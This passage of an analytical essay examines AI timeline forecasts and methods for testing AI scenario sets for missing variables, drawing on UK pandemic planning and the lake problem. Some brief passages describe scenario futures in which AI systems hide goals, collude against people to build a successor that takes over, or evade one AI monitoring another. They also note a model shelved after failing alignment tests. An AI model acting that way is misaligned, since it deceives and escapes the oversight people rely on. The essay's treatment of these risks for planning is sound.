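On the faster curve, the present abilities of AI hardly affect the date when it reaches a time horizon of 1,000 hours. An AI that starts at one hour needs about ten doublings to reach 1,000 hours, and one that starts at 15 nanoseconds needs roughly 48. Yet the second AI would reach it only about 15 months after the first.

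In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), the blogger titotal argued, among other things, that the model had very little empirical validation and that nothing in the data supported a curve steeper than exponential. The forecasters agreed that more validation would be good, but said they couldn't validate every part of the model without dropping factors they thought highly relevant. They also defended adjusting the results by judgment.

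Leaving out a factor for lack of data amounts to assuming that it has no effect, as in the toy model without feedback. But a guess about the shape of a curve can determine the resulting date, which readers can easily mistake for a measurement.

In December 2025 the forecasters released a new model in which users can set how much easier or harder each doubling gets, or turn off the steeper curve if they doubt it. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the new model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one, largely because the forecasters assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point. The project cautioned against trusting any model completely. For comparison, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one forecaster's median for the same milestone about a year and a half earlier, from late 2029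 to mid-2028, without a new model.

By August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) described "huge weaknesses" in relying on time horizons. It was unclear what horizon, if any, would be long enough for an AI to replace human programmers, and disagreement about the curve could produce vastly different dates. The update added two other ways to calibrate the model, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on AI companies' revenue.

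### The surprise of November 2026

Less than three months later, METR estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, inferred that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even with their most aggressive forecaster's settings, their model had given less than a 4% probability to a speed-up that large by November.

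A coverage score based on range would have counted this as a success, since some runs contained the speed-up. The forecasters treated it as a failure and tried to explain it. They considered both new parameter values and changes to the model's structure. Although they knew the model best, they reached no firm conclusion about which had been wrong.

They also filtered the model, keeping only the runs that matched METR's estimate. Those runs gave a median date of February 2027 for a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human researchers working without AI. Filtering is a quick way to use new evidence, but if the model's structure is wrong, the remaining runs may match the present for the wrong reasons and then diverge from what happens next.

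*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) objects to a link in the model that filtering can't test. The model treats the step from superhuman AI researchers to AI that beats top experts at nearly everything as just another milestone of AI research. Sceptics think this step could stall for other reasons, such as the need to collect data in other fields. METR studied only AI research, so its report can't settle that dispute, however fast research becomes.

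### A break in the trend

Another surprise came from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Loss measures the model's errors in prediction. OpenAI published the loss of models it had trained since 2022, tested on the company's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown.

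A common form of scaling law shows why. If $N$ is the amount of computing power used in training, the loss is

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}},$$

where $E$, $A$ and $\alpha$ are positive constants. When computing power grows by the same factor every year, the second term shrinks by the same percentage every year, so each yearly fall in loss is smaller than the one before. An analyst could sample a million values of $E$, $A$, $\alpha$ and the growth factor without finding one run that speeds up.

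The law itself could still be right, because the growth of computing power may have changed, or researchers may have found better ways to use it. The commenter gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for two years, then solved the problem and applied the accumulated research all at once. Nine months at the new rate lower the loss as much as about five years at the old one, which is a lot for a two-year backlog to explain. But the stalled years would also have lowered the old rate, so the break looks larger than it would have if progress hadn't stalled.

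*nostalgebraist's Shortform* similarly suggests that Anthropic's acceleration may be a one-time boost that OpenAI got earlier. On an index of AI capabilities, OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason step by step, and then held steady. Anthropic's doubled in late 2025. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* also finds that several measures sped up around the 2024 models, though it warns that progress may not have sped up on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

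In the toy model, a yearly gain that doubles from 10 points to 20 could come from a one-time boost or from feedback that doubles the gain every year. After a one-time boost, the next three years add 20 points each, or 60 in all. With feedback, they add 40, 80 and 160, or 280 in all. The data up to the present aren't enough to tell which is happening, so a planner needs scenarios for both.

The choice of measure adds another structural assumption. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss from the first stage of training doesn't capture reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to solve problems and write code. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability. A forecast that used only loss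 would have treated them as nearly equal.

### Using several models

If no single structure is safe, analysts can use several. Lifland and colleagues did this in November, setting simpler extrapolations beside their main model.

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Main model, filtered to match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent rate of improvement in AI's research judgment | July or September 2027 |
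| Extending the growth in how much AI speeds up software research per point of capability | July or December 2027 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Extending the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The dates span more than a year, although everyone was looking at much the same evidence. That spread shows how much the choice of method matters, and more runs of the main model could not have shown this. Comparing the methods also helps explain why the dates differ. The main model gives the earliest date partly because it includes AI speeding up its own development from now on, while the straight extrapolation of research judgment leaves this out.

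Agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it looks. The extrapolation of research judgment is a simplified version of the main model, and several methods rely on evidence about one company. In giving their final dates, the forecasters all assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. A war that cut off the supply of chips would disrupt several of these trends at once.

The cost of shared assumptions is easy to calculate. Suppose each model's error has a part that all the models share, with a standard deviation of $s$, and an independent part of its own, with a standard deviation of $e$. The average of $n$ models then has a typical error of

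$$\sqrt{s^2 + \frac{e^2}{n}}.$$

If both parts of the error are 12 months, one model is typically off by 17 months and the average of six by 13. Adding more models of the same kind cannot bring the average's error below 12 months. The models differ from each other only because of $e$, so if $e$ were two months, six models could agree to within a few months and all be off by about a year.

For example, the almost three thousand projections that missed the fall in solar prices shared limits on growth and cost. One crude model without those limits would have added more to the set than another thousand runs with them. An analyst who doubts an assumption should therefore look for a model that drops it, even if that model is worse in other ways.

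## Tests that can reveal a missing variable

An analyst has to identify a doubtful assumption before looking for a model that drops it, and likewise has to identify a missing variable before accounting for it. Four tests can reveal variables that a team has overlooked. They compare the team's scenarios with another team's variables, the results of a different method, a detailed account of causes, or the news.

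### Borrowing another team's variables

This test requires only two published scenario sets on the same subject. The analyst codes each team's scenarios using the other team's variables. If a variable has the same value in every scenario of a set, that set probably has a gap. A gap is also likely if a scenario fits none of a variable's values, or if two scenarios that one team treats as different get the same codes on all of the other team's variables.

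*The future of AI*, by the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, is a good set to compare with the UK government's 2026 set. It has five scenarios, each with two endings, built on two variables. The first is the pace of progress, which is either fast, with AI-automated research driving it towards fully autonomous general-purpose systems, or gradual, with a plateau and narrower systems. The second is whether development is concentrated in a single dominant actor or spread across several competing ones.

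Slow Burn and Open Frontier are easy to place on these variables because both have gradual progress and several competitors. Progress in Take-Off is clearly fast. Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy fit neither value for progress. In both, AI improves rapidly and becomes general, but mainly because companies scale up existing designs and make them more efficient. AI does much of the research, but with diminishing returns.

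The two variables make four cells. If the analyst classifies the two hard-to-classify scenarios as fast, no UK scenario combines gradual progress with a single dominant developer. If the analyst classifies them as gradual, Take-Off is the only fast scenario, and it can fill only one of the two fast cells. Either way, the UK set covers only two or three of the four cells.

The awkward fit also shows that the two variables used by the Centre for Future Generations cannot represent rapid progress driven by something other than automated research, although the Government Office for Science treats such progress as the continuation of current trends. The Centre may have simplified on purpose, since its full framework has more factors and it put relevance to policymakers first when it designed the scenarios.

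Scoring in the other direction reveals a gap in the UK axes. The Centre's Arms Race scenario can end in a war over Taiwan or in a tense truce. The next table compares these endings with four of the UK scenarios on the cooperation axis. The codes for the Centre's endings are rough, and another reader might choose different ones.

| Future | Relations between the AI powers | Cooperation code |
|---|---|---|
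| Transformation Economy (UK) | No war, but many countries depend on foreign AI | 1 |
| Take-Off (UK) | An arms race as tense as the Cold War | 1 |
| Open Frontier (UK) | Conflict in East Asia limits the supply of computing power | 2 |
| Augmented Growth (UK) | Rivalry continues, but allies share safety standards | 5 |
| Hot war (Centre) | The United States and China fight, and drones destroy chip factories | 1 |
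| Multipolar world (Centre) | A nuclear standoff leads to an AI truce with outside inspectors | 4 or 5 |

The code doesn't record whether there is a war. Open Frontier includes a conflict and still scores higher than Transformation Economy, which has none. The truce could score 4 or 5 because the highest code requires only that nations agree on standards and that supply chains are fairly stable, while rivalry and military uses of AI continue. Yet people in that future live under a constant threat of war. The Government Office for Science lists cooperation, conflict and supply chains as separate uncertainties, then combines them into one number. A department planning where to buy its chips would want them scored separately.

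The Centre's Take-off scenario suggests another candidate for a missing variable. In one of its endings, many AI systems have secretly acquired conflicting goals of their own, and they negotiate and build a joint successor that takes over. The UK's Take-Off describes one leading system with hidden goals. Both futures would score 1 on security, but an official who hopes to use one AI to watch another would face a different problem in each. In the UK version, the official needs to find a trustworthy second system, while in the Centre's version, even systems with conflicting goals work together against people.

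A positive result shows that another team thought a difference was worth writing about, but the analyst still has to check whether it would change how any plan performs. A negative result shows little if the teams resemble each other, as these two do. Both thank Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Hamish Hobbs for advice or comments. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the Centre's scenarios, describes the same methods the UK team used: expert consultation and morphological analysis, which removes incoherent combinations of values. As with capture-recapture estimates, a large overlap between similar people may only mean that they miss the same things.

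### Repeating the study with a different method

Two teams differ in many ways, so it's hard to tell why one included a variable and the other didn't. An alternative is to try different methods on the same research material. Andrew Curry and Wendy Schultz did this in "Roads Less Travelled", a chapter of *CLA 2.0*, edited by Inayatullah and Milojević (2015). In two workshops, they applied four methods to a charity's research on the future of civil society in Britain and Ireland.

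The first method was the ordinary two-by-two grid. One axis ran from top-down to bottom-up relations between people and institutions, and the other from "my identity" to "our identity".

The second, causal layered analysis, begins with what people commonly say about a subject, such as "by 2025 no-one will be volunteering for anything". The group looks for the social causes behind such statements, then for the worldviews and metaphors behind those causes. The group then changes the worldview or metaphor and works back up through the layers to describe a new future.

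In the third, the Manoa method, the group starts with a few emerging issues and traces their knock-on effects until those effects interact. In the fourth, the group starts with ready-made types of future, such as continued growth or a green society, and fills in the details.

| Method | Scenarios produced | Scale of the scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Two-by-two grid | 4 | All national |
| Causal layered analysis | 3 | One international, one national, one local |
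| Manoa | 1 | Society as a whole, at several scales |
| Ready-made types | 5 | Mainly national |

The grid scored 100% on its own axes, as any completed two-by-two grid does. But its scenarios were all about the nation state, and causal layered analysis showed that scale could vary. Curry and Schultz call the grid's sense of coverage "partly an illusion". If an analyst added scale as a third variable, with the values local, national and international, there would be 12 cells, and the four scenarios would cover 33% of them. None of the four was written for a charity that works in one town, for example.

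The Manoa group explored a future in which people live much longer, rarely retire, and so block the promotion of younger workers. It also considered mass surveillance and new forms of spirituality. All three issues came from the list of drivers that the charity's project had already compiled, so they were known possibilities rather than unknown unknowns. The grid couldn't include them once the group had settled on two axes.

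Curry and Schultz also noticed that the axis about identity was almost the same as one from a recent project for a different charity. Perhaps identity was important to both subjects, or perhaps the same consultants tended to think of it. Teams could easily check for repeated axes by comparing those from their last ten projects.

The study is weak evidence for comparing the methods. Each method had one short run, so the effect of the method can't be separated from the effect of the participants. Two colleagues had prepared the grid's axes in advance, while the Manoa group started from different material. Schultz had developed the Manoa method, and she and Curry judged the results. A stronger design would give each method to at least two groups. If two groups using the grid differed from each other as much as they did from groups using other methods, the method would not be the main reason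 for the differences.

These flaws matter less to someone searching for a missing variable. Scale was constant across the grid's scenarios but varied in another set, regardless of whether the method or the people caused the difference.

The test can't find a variable that is missing from the shared material and that no participant brings up. It can also miss a possibility that every group drops. The list of ready-made futures included collapse, but the group skipped it for lack of time, and none of the other methods produced a general collapse of society either. An analyst who compared only the finished scenarios would not have noticed that collapse was missing.

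### Asking how each future comes about

Both tests so far compare finished scenarios. Another approach is to ask experts to explain how a future would come about and note which factors their explanation needs. Eriksson, Hallding and Skånberg (2022) developed workshops of this kind for a project on geopolitics and sustainability, which they describe in *Ensuring representativity of scenario sets*. Their method, called structural variables intuitive logics, is intended to turn important unknown unknowns into questions that people can analyse.

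The workshop proceeds roughly as follows:

1. A small team of experts receives a "seed", a well-defined starting point for a scenario. Different teams get very different seeds.
2. The team writes a storyline of events that makes sense of the seed, and describes the state of the world at the end.
3. It draws that state as a diagram of causes and effects, including loops in which an effect feeds back into its own cause.
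4. It revises the events and the end state until they fit together.

The loops help show whether a future could last. If nothing in the diagram keeps the situation going, it is probably temporary and a poor basis for a long-term investment.

Eriksson and colleagues developed the method from a detailed critique of the two-by-two matrix. One weakness of the matrix is that its axes determine the main features of each ending before anyone has worked out what leads there, so a group can fill in all four boxes without discovering that an ending depends on something other than the two axes. Planners also disagree on how to use the matrix. *Re-thinking the 2X2 scenario method* contrasts two interpretations within a single school of scenario planning, each with advantages and drawbacks.

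An analyst can use the workshop to test for missing variables by listing every factor in the storylines and diagrams, then crossing out those that are already variables. In the UK scenarios, the factors left might include the reason progress slows. Slow Burn and Open Frontier both have a capability of 1, but in Slow Burn companies run into the limits of their designs, data and computing power, while in Open Frontier a geopolitical conflict disrupts the supply of chips.

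The cause of the slowdown affects what happens next. A peace agreement could restore the supply of chips, and progress might resume within a year or two. Better designs depend on research that could succeed suddenly or not at all. A government deciding how long it has to prepare should therefore treat the two futures differently, even though they have the same position on the capability axis.

The Centre for Future Generations' truce scenario contains the kind of loop the diagrams are meant to capture. The United States and China can't be sure that the other is obeying the agreement, so they rely on international inspectors and give them more authority after every crisis. The European Union, which is at the centre of this effort, argues that it can't monitor AI it doesn't understand and gets permission to develop its own. Someone then has to inspect the EU as well. The storyline depends on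 how well outsiders can verify an agreement. That is not one of the Centre's two main variables or a UK axis, although the UK's Augmented Growth narrative does mention that compliance is hard to confirm.

A factor that turns up this way is a good candidate for a missing variable because a story about the future depends on it, but it may be irrelevant to the decision, or the story may be wrong. Eriksson and colleagues report that diverse seeds led to distinctive scenarios. This is evidence that the scenarios varied, which is easier to achieve than finding a variable nobody had thought of. To test for new variables directly, researchers could ask the same experts to list variables before and after the workshop, then compare the gain with that of a group that spent the extra time brainstorming.

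If no new factor turns up, the experts may only have told stories they already found believable. Derbyshire (2025), in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, raises the possibility that people judge plausibility much as they judge probability. If so, asking experts for plausible scenarios would keep their thinking close to past events.

Asking for surprises directly is another option. Ilmola and Rovenskaya (2016), in *Three experiments*, include "shock scenarios" among their methods for exploring unknown unknowns. But a request for surprises can produce familiar answers. The Government Office for Science recommends testing plans against three types of shock and gives an example of each:

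- AI is too general for anyone to evaluate properly, so agreed safety checks fail.
- The big technology companies fall behind and don't catch up.
- Every country supports the same safety standards.

The first concerns the security axis, the second concerns distribution, and the third concerns cooperation. All three are worth testing, but none adds a variable to the Office's existing six.

### Coding real events

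Real events can reveal variables that nobody thought to include. The analyst collects events that happened after the scenarios came out and asks three questions about each one. Which axis, if any, would record it? Does it show that the world has reached or passed a point that the axis treats as extreme? If no axis records it, do the narratives still mention it?

The next table applies these questions to eight events from the six months after the UK government published its 2026 set.

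| Event | Axis that records it | Strains an end? | In the narratives? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 September: 25 Fields medallists criticise AI companies' pursuit of famous problems | None | – | Only a related worry about workers' skills |
| 25 September: a US court upholds the Pentagon's action against Anthropic | None | – | Yes, as government pressure on AI companies |
| 28 September: news breaks that OpenAI has shelved a model after safety tests | Security, in part | No | No |
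| 8 October: Anthropic announces a ban on cruelty to its models | None | – | Yes, as calls for AI rights |
| November: the US and Chinese presidents discuss AI guardrails | Cooperation | No | Partly, as standards shared by allies |
| 20 November: a mathematician releases a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with AI | Capability | Yes, the lower end | Yes, as AI that far outperforms experts in mathematics |
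| 24 November: a UK agency reports more hacking with AI | Security | No | Yes |
| 3 December: a forecast links dearer phones to AI's demand for memory chips | None | – | No |

This list is only an illustration and does not measure how much the axes leave out, because it includes several events chosen for looking hard to code. Eight launches of new AI models would all have fitted the capability axis, and the set would have looked complete. To estimate how often the axes miss an event, an analyst would need to set a rule for choosing events before coding any of them, such as taking the leading AI story in three newspapers every Monday. Two people should then code the events separately.

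The cyberattacks are the simplest case, and they belong somewhere in the middle of the security axis. CyberScoop reports in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) that the National Cyber Security Centre saw a marked rise in them from September but thought good security practice would have stopped nearly all of them. The talks between the presidents also fit an existing axis. Catherine Thorbecke writes in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Donald Trump said the two had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details.

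The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, fits on the capability axis but challenges the definition of its lowest code. According to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, published by Understanding AI in 2026, Levent Alpöge found the proof with Anthropic's model Claude. The lowest capability code describes AI in 2030 that supports discoveries but can't drive breakthroughs autonomously. Alpöge guided much of the work, so the definition may still barely hold because it includes the word "autonomously". But in the Slow Burn narrative, AI also struggles to produce novel insights in 2030, which is hard to reconcile with a proof from 2026. Only the narratives with a capability of 3 name mathematics as a field in which AI far outperforms experts.

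The shelved model is harder to score. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether AI behaves as its developers intend. The model's behaviour is a reason for a low security code, but the company's decision to hold it back is a reason for a higher one, and a single code can't record both. In Take-Off, developers dismiss safety concerns because of the race, and no UK narrative describes a company withholding its flagship model because it failed a test. Whether companies act on bad test results could be a separate variable.

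Two events appear in the narratives but not in the codes. The Next Web reports in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) that Anthropic had sought assurances that its AI would not be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, and the court upheld the designation. Two UK narratives state, in nearly identical wording, that the US government uses "a range of policy levers" to control the leading AI companies. One scenario has a distribution code of 3 and the other a 1, so the distribution axis evidently measures something other than this control.

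The other is the ban on cruelty, which Business Standard describes in *Can AI 'feel' pain?* (2026). The ban covers only extreme cases of sustained and needless abuse of Anthropic's models. In the Take-Off narrative, some people argue for AI rights because they believe machines are conscious. That passage is classified under adoption, but a country could use AI just as widely with or without such rights. The Centre's scenarios would have revealed the same gap, because some countries grant AI systems formal rights in one of the Take-Off endings.

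If something appears in the narratives but not in the codes, the writers thought of it and the encoding left it out. An analyst can fix this by rereading the narratives and adding a code. The memory shortage is a more serious omission because it appears in neither. Android Authority reports in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (2026) that the research firm IDC expects average smartphone prices to rise by about 29% in 2026. Long-term supply deals and AI orders take up about half of the available memory capacity.

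In the UK scenarios, a chip shortage slows AI down, but in this case AI causes the shortage, and people who may never use AI pay more for a phone. The narratives come closest to covering this when they mention AI's rising demand for energy. A department that wants everyone to use its services online would care about the price of a cheap phone, so AI's effect on what other buyers pay is a relevant variable for it.

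In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), Terence Tao and other Fields medallists accept that AI can solve major problems, but they say the goal of mathematics is understanding. On the UK axes, a solved problem counts as greater capability whether or not anybody understands the solution. The narratives cover the medallists' complaint only partly. The nearest passage is in Augmented Growth, where relying on AI weakens many workers' cognitive skills. The difference between more results and more understanding could affect what a research council funds.

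Nobody can dismiss real events as implausible, which gives them an advantage over the other tests. But events in 2026 can't reveal a variable that will first matter in 2029, and journalists report sudden events more readily than slow changes. So if every event in a sample fits an axis, the analyst has learned only that the axes cover recent news.

### Finding an omission and ruling one out

It takes only one example to prove that something is missing. An example is a pair of futures that the encoding $e$ puts in the same cell, although the distance between them measured by their effect on plans, $d_A$, is large:

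$$e(f) = e(g) \quad \text{and} \quad d_A(f, g) > c,$$

where $c$ is the largest difference the planner is willing to ignore. Take-Off as written has the codes 5, 2, 1, 4, 5 and 1. A version with a war over Taiwan could have the same six codes. If a plan depends on Taiwanese chips, the two futures can have very different results, and the axes must be missing a variable or using a category that is too coarse.

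As with any check on a list of AI futures, negative results can't prove that no such pair exists. They can still be evidence, but there is a limit to how reassuring they can be. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that a set lacks an important variable, and that each test would find it 60% of the time, independently of the others. After four negative tests, the chance of a missing variable falls to

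$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.4^4}{0.5 \times 0.4^4 + 0.5} \approx 2.5\%.$$

Now suppose that half of that 50% consists of variables that none of these tests could find, for instance because they depend on a concept nobody has yet. After four negative tests, the chance is

$$\frac{0.25 \times 0.4^4 + 0.25}{0.25 \times 0.4^4 + 0.25 + 0.5} \approx 34\%.$$

A hundred more negative tests would lower the probability that a variable is missing only to 33%. The limit depends on how likely the set is to lack a variable that no test can find, and the tests provide no data on that.

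An analyst can't tell from positive results when to stop testing, either. The tests on the UK set produced at least four candidates: war between the AI powers, the cause of a slowdown, government control of AI companies, and the cost of AI to other buyers. Adding all four as two-value variables would increase the number of cells from 15,625 to 250,000, and the next test might well produce a fifth candidate.

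## Whether a plan needs complete coverage

Planners may never find every missing variable, but they can ask whether their plan would work even if they don't. Researchers who study decisions under deep uncertainty recommend something close to this. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes ask which actions today would fit our long-term interests, instead of what the long-term future will bring. They look for near-term strategies that work across a vast range of futures, often ones that planners can adapt later.

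RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* describes the method as a cycle. Analysts run a proposed plan through many simulated futures and describe the conditions in which it fails as scenarios. Decision-makers then look for ways to fix those weaknesses, judge whether each fix is worth its cost, and repeat the cycle until they settle on a strategy.

The argument that a plan doesn't need complete coverage has three premises. Scenarios are meant to expose a plan's weaknesses, so a set doesn't have to depict every future. Different futures can make a plan fail in the same way, so a fix for one also protects against others, including some nobody listed. And planners can watch for futures they missed and revise the plan in time.

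A plan can work even when its scenarios are incomplete. A storm, a cyberattack or an overloaded grid could each cut a hospital's power. If the hospital's scenarios include only the storm, it will still buy a generator, and the generator will work in all three cases.

### What a plan has proved by surviving

Many scenario sets, including the UK government's, can fairly be described as tools for finding weaknesses in plans. A planner who finds a real weakness has learned something useful, however much the set leaves out.

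Coverage matters little while a plan is still failing tests, but the cycle ends when decision-makers are satisfied with how the plan performs. That is when they depend most on the scenarios' coverage, because a plan that fails no test could be strong, or the tests could have missed its weaknesses.

Grouping futures by how they break a plan also requires knowing the plan's weaknesses. The hospital's generator runs on diesel, so if a war cuts both the power and the fuel deliveries, the generator stops after a few days. "Loss of power" therefore covers two different failures, one in which the hospital can still get fuel and one in which it can't. Choosing variables by their relevance to a decision has the same limit. Still, a plan usually has far fewer weaknesses than there are possible futures, so looking for weaknesses is easier.

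### Four thousand plans for one lake

McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of Scenario Selection on Robustness*, measured how much the choice of scenarios affects a decision. They used the textbook lake problem, in which a town decides how much pollution to release each year for a century. Five inputs are uncertain: the average and the variability of natural pollution, the rates at which the lake removes and recycles phosphorus, and how much less the town values money in the future than money now. The researchers gave each input a fixed range and spread scenarios over those ranges in three ways:

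- in clusters around four very different futures
- along a line from bad values on every input to good values on every input
- evenly over the whole space

They built 300 sets of 20 to 100 scenarios and ran 4,611 pollution plans through them. They then calculated each plan's robustness, or how well it performs across a set, in 11 ways, such as by its average or worst result. They did this separately for the highest phosphorus level, the share of time the lake stays below its tipping point, and the economic benefit to the town.

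The way the scenarios were spread often changed a plan's robustness by more than 10%, but it usually made little difference to how the plans ranked. The clustered scenarios gave the most distinctive robustness values because they missed some levels of performance. The number of scenarios had little effect. A town using differently spread sets would therefore get different estimates of how often its lake would stay clean, but mostly the same answer about which plan kept it cleaner.

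Rankings changed more when robustness depended on how lopsided a plan's results were, or on the plan's best result for keeping the lake below its tipping point. In the second case, almost every plan scored 100% in some favourable future, so the plans were nearly tied and tiny differences could reorder them.

Kendall's tau, the measure of agreement, also gives no special weight to the top of the list. It compares the order of every pair of plans and runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. If the best of 100 plans moves to last place and the rest stay in order, tau falls only from 1 to 0.96. A town that can adopt only one plan should therefore check whether the same plan still ranks first.

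The lake's equations suggest why the rankings were so stable. If one plan releases less pollution than another every year, it leaves less phosphorus in the lake whatever values the five inputs take. Worse conditions raise the phosphorus under both plans without changing their order. More generally, let $u(a, f)$ again be the value of plan $a$ in future $f$. If

$$u(a, f) > u(b, f) \quad \text{for every future } f \text{ in the model},$$

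then $a$ has both a better average and a better worst case than $b$ on any set of scenarios drawn from that model. The order can change only if the set includes futures in which $b$ wins.

An omitted variable can create such futures. Suppose plan $a$ is cleaner only because it relies on a treatment chemical from a single foreign supplier. If the model has no variable for that supply, $a$ wins in every run. If the supplier stopped exporting, $b$ could win easily, but no set of scenarios over the five inputs would show it. All 300 sets shared the same equations, inputs and ranges, so the study doesn't show what happens when one of these is wrong.

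McPhail and colleagues say their results are probably specific to the lake. They also describe an airport study in which the ranking of plans did reverse. A fixed plan did better than an adaptable one when the scenarios covered a narrow range of future demand, but worse when they covered a wide range. This makes sense if flexibility costs money, because the airport benefits from it only when demand differs greatly from what it expected.

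### Ready for flu

Britain's pandemic planning relied on the idea that preparing for one future protects against others. Its slogan was "ready for flu, ready for anything". *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024), the first report of the UK's public inquiry into COVID-19, concludes that the country prepared for the wrong pandemic. The government's only pandemic strategy, from 2011, was for influenza. Officials believed they could adapt it to other diseases, but the government virtually abandoned it when COVID-19 arrived.

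The national risk assessments had two main scenarios for infectious disease. The 2019 versions were:

| | Influenza pandemic | New infectious disease |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 820,000 | 200 |
| Other casualties | 32.8 million | 2,000 |
| Effect of the response | Not taken into account | Basic contact tracing controls the outbreak |

By June 2023, COVID-19 had killed more than 225,000 people in the UK, well inside the range of deaths in the two scenarios. An analyst who scored the scenarios by that range would have missed the gap, which appears when the scale of the outbreak is considered together with whether the authorities try to stop it. One scenario had a huge outbreak that nobody tried to stop, and the other had a small outbreak that contact tracing stopped. Neither had a huge outbreak that the authorities tried to stop, which is what Britain faced in 2020. Hallett writes that COVID-19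 fell into this gap, along with border screening, quarantine and contact tracing on a large scale.

The influenza scenario was more than three times as deadly as COVID-19 had been by then, so planners hadn't simply been too optimistic. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that planning for harder scenarios often yields tools that also work in easier ones. That didn't happen here, because the influenza strategy assumed that nobody could stop the disease and concentrated on coping with the deaths.

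Hallett's evidence also casts doubt on Mengesha and colleagues' explanation that planners overlooked spread by people without symptoms. She lists infection without symptoms as widespread in every influenza pandemic from 1918 to 2009, but it wasn't widespread in SARS, the 2002 to 2003 coronavirus outbreak that was the model for the smaller scenario. Planners therefore had reason to expect it in a pandemic, but not in the kind of outbreak they meant to control by tracing contacts.

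The planners had left out the possibility of a coronavirus pandemic, but other people already knew about it, so COVID-19 was not an unknown unknown in any strong sense. An expert told the inquiry that such a pandemic had been a "reasonable bet" before 2020. Katharine Hammond, who ran the unit responsible for the risk assessments, said it lacked the capacity to develop several pandemic scenarios.

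Measures built for one disease can work against another if they exist on a large enough scale. After a 2015 outbreak of MERS, which like COVID-19 is caused by a coronavirus, South Korea added isolation beds and built a network of laboratories that could expand testing quickly. In January 2020 it detected COVID-19 cases and rapidly isolated people who might be contagious. Britain also had a programme for dangerous new diseases, but its treatment centres for airborne ones routinely provided only eight beds in total.

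Britain also had a chance to revise its plans. In February 2016, officials simulated a large outbreak of MERS in an exercise called Alice. They came away with a list of actions, which included preparing a briefing on how South Korea had quarantined about 17,000 people and comparing quarantine with self-isolation. The Department of Health completed neither. Officials had identified the right questions four years before the pandemic, but nobody was responsible for answering them.

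This does not mean that a government needs complete coverage. Hallett agrees with two expert witnesses that it would be unreasonable to expect the UK to be fully prepared for an unknown disease on the scale of COVID-19. She recommends a wider set of scenarios that represent the different risks and the range of each.

### Fifteen scenarios, mostly about terrorism

A larger set can be lopsided too. The United States used 15 National Planning Scenarios to draw up its Target Capabilities List, which sets out what the country must be able to do in an emergency. Mengesha and colleagues report that the 12 scenarios about terrorism skewed the list towards that threat and away from others, but they don't say by how much.

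Suppose one capability helps in all 12 terrorism scenarios and none of the other three, while a second helps in four of the terrorism scenarios and all three of the others. The first would help in 12 scenarios in total and the second in seven.

| Capability | Share of all 15 scenarios | Share if terrorism and other threats count equally |
|---|---|---|
| Helps only against terrorism | 80% | 50% |
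| Helps against several threats | 47% | 67% |

Here the choice of scenarios changes the ranking, unlike in most of the lake results, because each capability is better in different futures. The more general capability ranks lower even though it would probably be more useful against a threat that nobody listed. Some preparations for terrorism are also general. A hospital that can treat bombing victims can also treat people hurt in an earthquake.

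A list that isn't revised regularly can go out of date. According to Mengesha and colleagues, scenarios from the mid-2000s kept shaping this one long after the threats had changed.

### Preparing for AI futures that nobody listed

Several British officials and scientists told the COVID-19 inquiry that they now favoured flexible capabilities over detailed plans. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser during the pandemic, said it was impossible to prepare a specific response for every eventuality, but that some generic capabilities matter in all of them.

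The pilot by Mengesha and colleagues gives this approach some support for AI. It compared several rules a government might use to set priorities, such as choosing whatever helps in the most scenarios without backfiring, or insuring against the worst cases. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every rule. A government could therefore begin with these before deciding which AI future is most likely.

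But the ranking changed when the team counted only capabilities that could decide the outcome of a crisis. Mobilising institutions met that standard in 4% of scenarios, while containing AI systems already in use met it in 32%, the highest share of any capability. Coordination helps in many crises but isn't enough to end them. The results are tentative, but the difference between helping in a crisis and deciding its outcome matters for any list of general preparations.

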